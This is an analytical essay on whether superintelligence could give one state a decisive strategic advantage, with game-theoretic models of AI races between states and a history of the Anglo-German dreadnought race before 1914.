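One can work out what a controlling technology requires by asking what the losing side could do about it. It could develop the technology itself, copy it, stop the leader from finishing, or threaten to retaliate with the weapons it already has. The claim is true only if all of these fail, so four things must hold:

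- **Speed:** the lead is large and arrives quickly.
- **Copying:** rivals cannot steal or reproduce the technology in time.
- **Prevention:** rivals cannot stop it beforehand, whether by sabotage, attack or threats.
- **Deterrence:** it defeats the deterrent that rivals already have, above all nuclear retaliation.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out much of this reasoning for superintelligence. They point out that advantage is relative. If AI improved military power only gradually, other states could keep rough parity by running their own projects, or could see what was coming and interfere.

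A technology that meets all four conditions gives a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). The holder would still have to use that lead. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI competition, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line. For its win to last, in their view, a state would have to conquer its competitor, destroy its ability to do AI research and keep watch over it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation. They think politicians who talk about winning should say whether they mean this.

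The claim is more demanding than it sounds because all four conditions must hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent. But the conditions are closely connected, because a sufficiently sudden jump would leave rivals little time to copy the technology, attack it or protect their nuclear forces. Much of the dispute about AI is therefore about how quickly it will advance.

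### The case for superintelligence

Bostrom compared how long the leading project takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence with how far behind the next project is. If the transition takes days or weeks and the runner-up is several months behind, the leader will finish before anyone else has started, so its lead may be decisive. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and a lead of several months may be trivial.

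People usually expect a fast transition because AI could take over AI research. Better systems would then build even better ones, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of those asked thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who consider "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down.

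In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army with very small losses of its own, a result he attributed to a technological lead of twenty or thirty years. He reasoned that if superintelligence compressed decades of progress into a few years, a lead of a year or two might have the same effect. He also thought superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defence work.

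The Gulf War supports this argument's claim about speed. It isn't evidence about deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If Iraq had been able to destroy an American city, the coalition might not have attacked.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more conditional case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear, even if temporary, lead in powerful AI and use it to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would then offer to share the benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. At best, he thought, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. His plan included denying rivals advanced chips and the equipment for making them. His argument therefore relies partly on governments to make the technology hard to copy, rather than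 assuming that rivals would be unable to catch up if left alone.

### Can rivals keep up?

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of Power*, doubt that AI will change the military balance suddenly. They studied electricity, which, like AI, is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry. They concluded that such technologies affect armed forces broadly but after long delays, and favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. On this view, the country that makes a breakthrough first may gain less than the one that uses it most widely.

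Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether any single step in AI would be decisive. Suppose AI passes through numbered levels of capability. Racing makes sense if reaching some level would let a state dominate every rival below it, including one just a level behind. But perhaps a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 and not one at level 29. It would then need a large lead, and a small one would give it little advantage. They add that a rival can steal a model. They report that AI companies were generally thought to be at the second or third step of a five-step security scale, where the top step means resisting the best-resourced state hackers.

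Companies can also learn rivals' ideas legally. In 2017 Google published its design for the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and Arbel and Tokson note that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but competitors could see from the release that the approach succeeded, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had done this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

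Some technologies have been much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced machines for printing chips have lasted for decades. Those leads rest on factories, huge investments and practical skills, which rivals can't download. AI also depends on them, through its chips and power supply, so a country could lose its lead in algorithms but keep one in computing. Tuquero (2026) described roughly that situation in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*. Experts put the best Chinese models only a few months behind, while the United States had a commanding lead in the quality and quantity of chips.

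Arbel and Tokson are less convincing on self-improving AI. They expect returns to diminish, and competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. Diminishing returns would keep the gap small. But if progress were still accelerating when the second country started, the first would already be moving faster, and the gap would grow before it shrank. The outcome would then depend on how soon shortages of chips, electricity or new ideas slowed the leader, and nobody has yet measured that for AI systems doing most of their own research.

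### What does a gap of a few months show?

The gap of a few months that Tuquero reported in January 2026 counts against the idea that the leaders already had something their rivals could not reproduce. It also allows a rough check on Aschenbrenner's argument. If the gap is three months and AI made all technology advance ten times faster than normal, the lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, far less than the lead he attributed to the Gulf War coalition. For three months to equal twenty-five years, progress would have to be a hundred times faster than normal, and the leader would have to build and deploy the resulting weapons within those three months.

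The check holds only if the gap stays at three months, and it might not. Followers have kept close partly because companies sell access to their best models, which lets competitors study them and train on their answers. If a government kept its most advanced system secret, followers would have to rely on theft or independent discovery. Outsiders also cannot compare models that companies have not released. Above all, nobody can tell from estimates made while progress is fairly steady whether a sudden jump is coming, and in Bostrom's scenario the gap would look just as small a month before the jump.

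### Can rivals stop it first?

If the prize were as large as advocates of racing say, rivals would have strong reason to stop anyone else from winning it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or believed they could win themselves. But the case for racing depends on governments understanding the stakes, and a project of this size would be hard to hide. If rivals think they can win, the leader cannot be sure of victory. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a threatened state might launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, despite the dangers, rather than accept permanent inferiority.

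Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would go that far. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival country. Rivals are therefore most likely to act when the leading state has announced that it intends to dominate them, and those that don't take superintelligence seriously are the most likely to miss their chance to stop it.

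### The nuclear obstacle

A country whose AI system nobody could copy or stop would still face other countries' nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that claims of domination fail for this reason. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny fraction of its economic output, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon says nuclear weapons turned conflict between great powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one, and economic growth from AI, however large, would not change this.

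To escape retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon the other side might use in reply or a near-perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 hidden weapons, the chance of destroying all of them would be only 13 per cent.

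Some strategists worry more about cyberattacks, however, because the failures might not be independent. A single breach of the enemy's command system might disable every weapon at once. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate their command systems more strictly from outside networks and combine encryption with printed tables of random codes.

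He thinks a defender has many other options, even without advanced AI of its own:

- It can deploy decoys and choose its movements at random, since no system can predict a coin toss made in private.
- If the oceans become transparent, it can move missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces.
- If missile defences become very good, it can use manoeuvring hypersonic missiles or underwater drones, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

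A world in which nuclear powers hide bombs in each other's cities would be frightening, even if deterrence survived. Fearon accepts that the scramble to restore deterrence could be dangerous and costly. He also concedes that an AI system able to control people's minds would defeat his argument, though he considers such a system fanciful.

Rendall and colleagues object to Fearon's reluctance to reason about powers we cannot yet conceive of. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They add that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Rendall and colleagues are right that more may be possible than present human ingenuity can achieve. But that does not make domination likely, and Fearon's case rests largely on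 problems that more intelligence may not solve, such as missing information and the impossibility of a realistic test.

His case is weakest when countries have little time to respond. Most of the countermeasures take years to build, and he expects the pace to depend on politics and bureaucracy. The attacker would face the same delays, because it has to turn its new ideas into factories, weapons and trained crews. Deterrence probably survives if both sides move at human speed, but it might fail if one side's AI systems could build and operate weapons much faster than the other side could adapt. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so even a lead in AI far short of a decisive strategic advantage could make them vulnerable unless a nuclear-armed ally protected them.

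### Racing for an illusory prize

A government does not have to be convinced of any of this to start racing. It only has to think the danger possible. Let *p* be the chance that the technology really is decisive and the rival is trying to get it, *q* the amount by which racing lowers the chance of losing in that case, *L* the loss from being dominated and *c* the cost of racing. Racing then looks worthwhile if

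*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a government sets *L* at 1,000 and *c* at 20. If racing would halve its chance of losing, it should race even when *p* is only 5 per cent, since the left side is then 25. If national survival is at stake, a very small *p* is enough to justify racing. But the calculation, like Richard Perle's advice to arm when in doubt, treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If racing leads the rival to race as well, *p* rises, and so does the chance of an accident or a war.

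Arbel and Tokson describe this as a self-fulfilling belief, because each round of spending seems to confirm that the race was real all along. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect a technology to do rather than on what it can do. Even if Fearon is right about submarines and decoys, an unconvinced government might still attack its rival's data centres. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even an unfounded fear of a nuclear first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

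Lowering the expected value of winning a race can turn it from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. They cut mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and then racing alone to 3 because the advantage may never appear. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly, racing still does no worse than restraint in their table, since a state gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and gets 1 rather than 0 by racing if its rival races. But any further doubt about the value of winning would make the game a stag hunt, in which a state that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too.

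Doubts about whether a technology would give a decisive advantage help only if both governments have them and each knows the other does. A government that privately thinks such an advantage is a fantasy still has to reckon with a rival that believes in it.

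## How much distrust does it take to start a race?

In a stag hunt, the payoffs determine how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back while the rival races 1. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 1/2, so the state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

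Suppose that holding back while the rival races would be a disaster, worth −8 instead of 1. The state then holds back only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Neither government has become greedier, and both still like mutual restraint best, but a one in ten chance that the rival is racing is now enough to make a state race.

Finally, suppose the technology is dangerous in itself, so that both states pay a further 9 if either of them races.

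| Outcome, from one state's side | Original payoffs | Being left behind is a disaster | Racing also endangers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | −7 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 1 | −8 | −17 |
| **Confidence needed to hold back** | **1/2** | **10/11** | **1/2** |

The shared danger brings the threshold back down to 1/2, entirely because restraint now beats racing by 10 instead of 1 when the rival holds back. If the rival races, both states lose the 9 whatever the first one does, so restraint is still worse by 10. A state that is certain its rival will race (*p* = 0) therefore still races, but it now gets −7 instead of 2, and restraint would give it −17 instead of −8.

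The same rule covers all three columns. Let *g* be what a state gains by holding back if its rival does too, and *l* what it loses by holding back if its rival races. Restraint pays when

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

A shared catastrophe makes *g* larger and leaves *l* alone.

### How a few aggressors can start a race

Governments must estimate *p* by guessing at each other's motives, and each knows the other is guessing too. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this to going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. The burglar may prefer to leave quietly, but he may also think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot.

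Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, turned Schelling's story into a model in which two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds bears a cost *c*, which may include moral or political reluctance as well as money, and gains a small amount *m* if the other has not built. A government that does not build loses *d* if the other does. Each knows its own cost but only the range of costs the other might have. Since *d* is larger than any possible cost, either government would build if it were sure the other would. Only a government with a cost below *m* would build whatever the other did.

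For example, let *d* be 10 and *m* be 0.08, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 8. One government in a hundred is an aggressor that always builds. A government that is slightly more reluctant has to allow for a 1 per cent chance of losing 10, so it builds as well, which raises the share that builds to 2.2 per cent. Governments that are a little more reluctant still then build because of this larger risk, and the share rises to 3.8 per cent. It passes half at the eleventh step and reaches everyone at the fourteenth. This all happens in the two governments' reasoning, before either has built anything. In the model's only equilibrium, both governments are certain to build, although the chance that at least one is an aggressor is only about 2 per cent.

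The chain runs to the end if, for every possible cost *c*,

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c*

where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments whose cost is no higher than *c*. An even spread of costs meets this condition. A population with few governments just short of aggression does not. If 99 per cent of governments had costs between 4 and 8, a 1 per cent chance of losing 10 would not persuade any of them to build, and they could all safely hold back.

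This answers part of Schweller's objection that any real danger must come from a greedy state. The chain needs a few greedy states to start it, but they can be so rare that neither government is likely ever to meet one. Each government must also be unsure what the other wants. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the chain cannot start if everybody knows what one of the two governments wants.

### When talk prevents it

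Nobody in this model can enforce a promise, so an arms treaty is only talk. Talk seems useless at first, because every government wants the other to disarm and will say whatever achieves that. If tough governments simply called themselves hawks and milder ones doves, an arms race would still be certain.

Baliga and Sjöström found a less obvious pattern that does work. The aggressors and those closest to them call themselves doves, and so does the reluctant majority. The governments in between, which are fairly tough but would hold back if they were sure of the other side, call themselves hawks. The outcome depends on the pair of messages:

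- Two self-declared hawks both hold back, because each has learned that the other is not an aggressor.
- A hawk and a dove both build.
- Two doves hold back if both belong to the reluctant majority, but an aggressor posing as a dove builds.

The fairly tough governments accept more arms races in return for knowing what the other side will do. By declaring themselves, they also separate from the doves, which removes the group that had spread suspicion from the aggressors to everyone else. If aggressors are rare enough, nearly every meeting is between two sincere doves, and the chance of an arms race drops from certainty to almost zero.

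A sincere dove occasionally trusts an aggressor and loses *d*. Baliga and Sjöström show that no form of talk can prevent this without making an arms race certain again. Their example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. As an example of a hawk, they give Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded arms control agreements with it.

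Talk does not help if the two sides ignore each other's messages, which they can always do, or if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström think a large advantage from moving first makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. That would make it harder to talk rivals out of racing for a technology that gives the winner control.

### The first model of an AI race

Much of the later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe, so a team that wins with care of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how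 much the teams mind losing to each other. At 1, teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and ability ranges from 0 to 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by being careless. Adding teams reduces the danger, however, when each team knows its own ability but not the others', and ability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

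Surprisingly, the race in this model is safest when teams don't know their own capability or their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to cut corners. This doesn't necessarily contradict the usual advice for a stag hunt, which is to let the other side inspect. Inspection is meant to show whether a rival is racing, while the dangerous knowledge in this model is how good the rival would be at it. But an inspector who counts a country's chips learns something about both. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

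Low enmity in this model can also mean that a disaster is much worse than losing, because only the relative size of the payoffs matters. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −9, enmity is 0.1. With five teams that all know each other's ability, the chance of disaster then falls from 67 per cent to about 12 per cent. Fear of disaster therefore makes teams more careful in this model, because care makes a disaster less likely if they win.

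### When danger turns the race into a stag hunt

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every team was already competing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, ask in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* whether two countries would choose to compete at all. In their model, exactly one country will develop AGI. It receives *A* and the other receives *B*. Each country can go at a baseline pace or accelerate, which means spending less on reducing risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Both lose *c* if either accelerates.

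By accelerating, a country therefore gains

*G* = (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

If *G* is larger than the shared cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For instance, if *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, then *G* is 20, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 10 and a stag hunt when *c* is 30.

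Under their payoffs, restraint is the better choice when *p*, the probability that the rival will hold back, is greater than *G*/*c*. With *G* at 20, a country must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back if *c* is 30, but only more than 10 per cent sure if *c* is 200. If it is certain that the rival will accelerate, it loses *c* whatever it does, so accelerating is better by 20 however large *c* is.

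Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. If the prize outweighs the danger, restraint is more likely to last when AGI seems far off and steady progress brings higher returns than rushing. A country can threaten to race forever if its rival cheats, but the threat deters little if the next round may be the last. Belief that AGI is close can therefore weaken cooperation even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

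*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from fewer assumptions. A state that builds superintelligence alone either wins or destroys everyone. If neither state builds it, each gets a payoff of 0. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being attractive once the chance of doom passes 10 per cent. If doom is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

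It does affect how much trust a state needs. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state just above the threshold must be almost certain that its rival will hold back before it does the same. An agreement can therefore be possible in principle but require more confidence than any government has. Katzke and Futerman also regard the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a series of game models could create conditions for cooperation.

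### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes the opposite, that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe does not deter. Tan's model starts near the end of a race, with two players deciding whether to deploy AGI first.

The leader pays a cost *I* to deploy. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the leader collects its value *V*, minus any share that goes to the follower. Otherwise both suffer the catastrophe, *D*. Leaving the follower's share at zero, the payoffs are

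Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player deploys as soon as π*V* is greater than *I*.

Suppose the chance of safety is 85 per cent, a catastrophe would cost each player 20, deployment costs 1 and the AGI is worth 3. The leader can expect to lose 1.45 and the follower 3, so each player would rather lead. Both would get 0 if neither deployed, but the comparison leaves out that option. With these numbers, players deploy at a loss whenever the AGI is worth between about 1.2 and 4.7, a range Tan calls the suicide region. If a catastrophe would cost 100, the top of the range rises to about 19 and the bottom stays the same, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players act against their own interest.

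Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive. The damage from retaliation is therefore a reason only against striking. In the AGI race, waiting protects nobody because the rival deploys anyway.

The effect is stronger if each player thinks its own system would be the safer one. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 85 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 per cent chance. The player now loses 5 instead of 3 by following, and the larger the catastrophe, the more urgent getting there first seems. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and concludes that a limited AI disaster, which many people expect to serve as a warning, could speed up a race between such players.

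Tan therefore proposes changing the payoffs. A treaty that gave the loser half the prize would remove the reason to deploy first. Developers could also deposit money that they would forfeit by deploying a system without an independent safety certificate. To close the gap completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player, which Tan admits is impossible for a global catastrophe. Monitoring helps early in a race, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind has no reason to hurry. It can do harm near the end, because a laggard that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system.

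### Restraint against a rival that races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that a catastrophe can deter, and even that it can deter a state whose rival is certain to race. Two states choose between racing and pausing, and the result depends on four variables:

- the capability gap between the front-runner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
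- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of winning safely
- uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

They assume that a state that wins while racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a state that wins while pausing has none. Since a pausing state can still win, "pausing" here is closer to careful development than to stopping.

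The variables produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. Putting numbers into their formulas shows where each begins, for example when two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels they illustrate.

- **Preemption:** if the catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
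- **Trust:** between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state prefers to do whatever the other does, as in a stag hunt.
- **Safe Harmony:** above about 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races.
- **Subversion:** this requires a capability gap. Suppose the front-runner would win 88 per cent of the time if both chose the same policy. Between about 1.4 and 3.6 times, it pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it.

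Greater uncertainty about the technology allows for restraint. At the higher level of uncertainty, the two boundaries for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers both boundaries.

### Does it matter that the race has already begun?

Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. They consider countries that have not yet decided whether to race, while Tan considers a race already under way. This explanation holds up because the shared cost in Abraham and colleagues' model also cancels out once the rival is accelerating. The two models therefore agree about what a state should do in that case and differ only over whether to assume that the rival is accelerating.

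Timing does not explain the disagreement with Roussel and colleagues, because their figure of 8.9 is for a state whose rival is already racing. That state has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it races too and an 18 per cent chance if it pauses. By pausing, it gives up about 0.24 of the value of the prize. But if it pauses and still wins, the winner is careful rather than reckless, so pausing lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12.3 per cent. That reduction of 2.7 percentage points makes up for the lost 0.24 if the catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

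In general, if the rival is certain to race, racing is worthwhile when

*G* > *r* × *D*

where *G* is what a state gains by racing, *D* is the damage from a catastrophe, and *r* is how much the state's own decision to race adds to the chance of one. Tan sets *r* at zero by giving the follower the same chance of ruin as the leader, and a catastrophe multiplied by zero has no effect, whatever its size. Roussel and colleagues make *r* positive. For a developer that believes it is the safest, *r* is negative, which produces the saviour premium.

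So Tan's result holds only if the rival will certainly race and holding back would not make a catastrophe any less likely. Relaxing either assumption restores deterrence. In the example at the start of this section, a state that thinks its rival has only a 5 per cent chance of holding back should still hold back if the shared loss is above 189.

The second assumption is harder to judge. If a state that pauses really stops work, it cannot win, and the benefit that Roussel and colleagues describe disappears. Their own formulas support this, since halving the lower level of uncertainty cuts the pausing state's chance of winning from 18 per cent to about 5 per cent. The catastrophe then has to be about 53 times as bad as winning is good before pausing is worthwhile.

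But a state might reduce the danger by holding back even if it cannot win. A rival has less reason to cut corners when nobody is close behind. This is true of the leading team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when all the teams know each other's ability. Two reckless projects may also be more dangerous than one. Most of the models leave out this added danger because they stop when somebody wins, although Abraham and colleagues list it as a possible extension. In the opening example, if the shared cost were 9 with one racer and 20 with two, a state whose rival was certain to race would get −18 by racing and −17 by holding back.

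One state's choice probably has some effect on the danger, so Tan's result is best read as a limiting case. But the effect may be small, and a small *r* deters only governments that regard the catastrophe as many times worse than defeat.

### The numbers nobody has

Analysts can roughly estimate the capability gap from the performance of published models and the supply of chips. They have no comparable data on most of the other inputs. Nobody has measured how likely a rival is to hold back, how many governments would race regardless, how much speed a country gains by neglecting safety, or how much power the winner would have.

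Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent chance of catastrophe on expert opinion. They cite surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but acknowledge that median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5 per cent. In their model, the same number sets both how much risk a racing state takes and how much speed it gains, so lowering it to 5 per cent makes racing safer but also less useful. Two equal states can then begin to trust each other only when a catastrophe would be about 2.9 times as bad as winning would be good, up from 1.6 times, while a state pauses alone at about 5.2 times, down from 8.9.

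How bad a catastrophe would be compared with victory is partly a value judgement that no experiment could settle. Tan calls both the damage and the chance of a safe system unobservable. One government might think extinction a thousand times worse than defeat while another thinks the two about equally bad. Roussel and colleagues, like Abraham and colleagues, assume that both states see the danger the same way. But if only one state is frightened enough to prefer mutual restraint, the other will race and the first may have to follow.

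Governments act on their beliefs about the risk, so an observer might learn more from changes in those beliefs than from any estimate of the true risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, and cite open letters, international summits and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. This evidence shows alarm, but not whether a government would put the harm at one, five or fifty times the value of winning.

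## Did fear drive the naval race between Britain and Germany?

The battleship race before the First World War is a good test of the security dilemma, because historians can compare what officials on both sides said in public with what they wrote in private. Fear explains Britain's part in the race much better than Germany's. Germany began building for other reasons, although its leaders grew more frightened as the race went on.

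### Tirpitz's plan

In 1897 Germany had a powerful army and a modest navy. Kaiser Wilhelm II, an admirer of Mahan's book on sea power, put Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz in charge of the Imperial Naval Office that year. Tirpitz got two Navy Laws through the Reichstag, the German parliament. The law of 1898 provided for eleven new battleships in seven years, and the law of 1900 roughly doubled the planned fleet.

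Under his "risk" theory, Tirpitz planned a fleet smaller than Britain's but strong enough that Britain could defeat it only by losing too many ships to face France and Russia afterwards. He expected that Britain would then avoid war and make concessions to Germany overseas. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, he wanted two large warships for every three British ones, to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power. According to Seligmann's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016), Tirpitz calculated that Britain would need at least 90 battleships to be certain of beating 60 German ones, and thought it could neither pay for nor crew that many.

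The theory assumed that Britain would stay on bad terms with France and Russia. But Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, partly because it was worried about Germany.

### The dreadnoughts

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten heavy guns when most battleships had four. The new ship made every older battleship less valuable, and Britain had more of those than any other country, so Germany could compete from a more equal start. The Reichstag paid for ships of the new type in 1906, and in 1908 it raised the rate to four a year for the next four years.

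The table shows the dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers (faster ships with similar guns but thinner armour) in each year's programme. The British figures include three ships that Australia, New Zealand and the Malay States paid for.

| Programme year | Britain | Germany | British total so far | German total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
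| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 1909 | 10 | 4 | 22 | 13 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 | 27 | 17 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 | 32 | 21 |
| 1912 | 5 | 2 | 37 | 23 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 | 42 | 26 |

Britain's Liberal government wanted to spend money on social reform, and it cut its warship orders while Germany's rose. If both countries had kept ordering at their 1908 rates, Germany would have overtaken Britain with the 1910 shipbuilding programme.

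### The scare of 1909

Britain could tolerate a temporary lull because its shipyards were faster than anyone else's. If a rival sped up, Britain could start later and still finish first. It was therefore in the position Jervis describes, of a state that can wait to see what the other side does. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, shows how the Admiralty came to think it had lost this advantage. From 1905 British naval attachés reported that German shipyards were growing and that the arms firm Krupp was expanding its heavy-gun workshops. By July 1908 the director of naval intelligence believed that Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year.

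In the autumn the attaché in Berlin reported that Germany had placed contracts for ships of the 1909 programme about six months early. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms manufacturer Vickers, went to Danzig to check. The Schichau shipyard refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw work starting on a battleship that Germany was not supposed to have ordered yet.

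The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It now feared Germany would have 17, or even 21, while Britain would have 18. The Admiralty asked for six new ships, but Winston Churchill and other ministers who wanted to limit spending offered four. A public campaign demanded eight under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The cabinet agreed to four at once and four more if necessary. It ordered the second four that summer, by which time Austria and Italy were also planning dreadnoughts.

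Germany actually had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. Tirpitz had admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early, but said he did it to get a better price and that the ships would not be finished any sooner. He was right about the timing. German yards still took 36 to 40 months to build a large warship, because the navy kept changing its designs and its armour suppliers delivered late. The British had seen the new workshops but not these delays.

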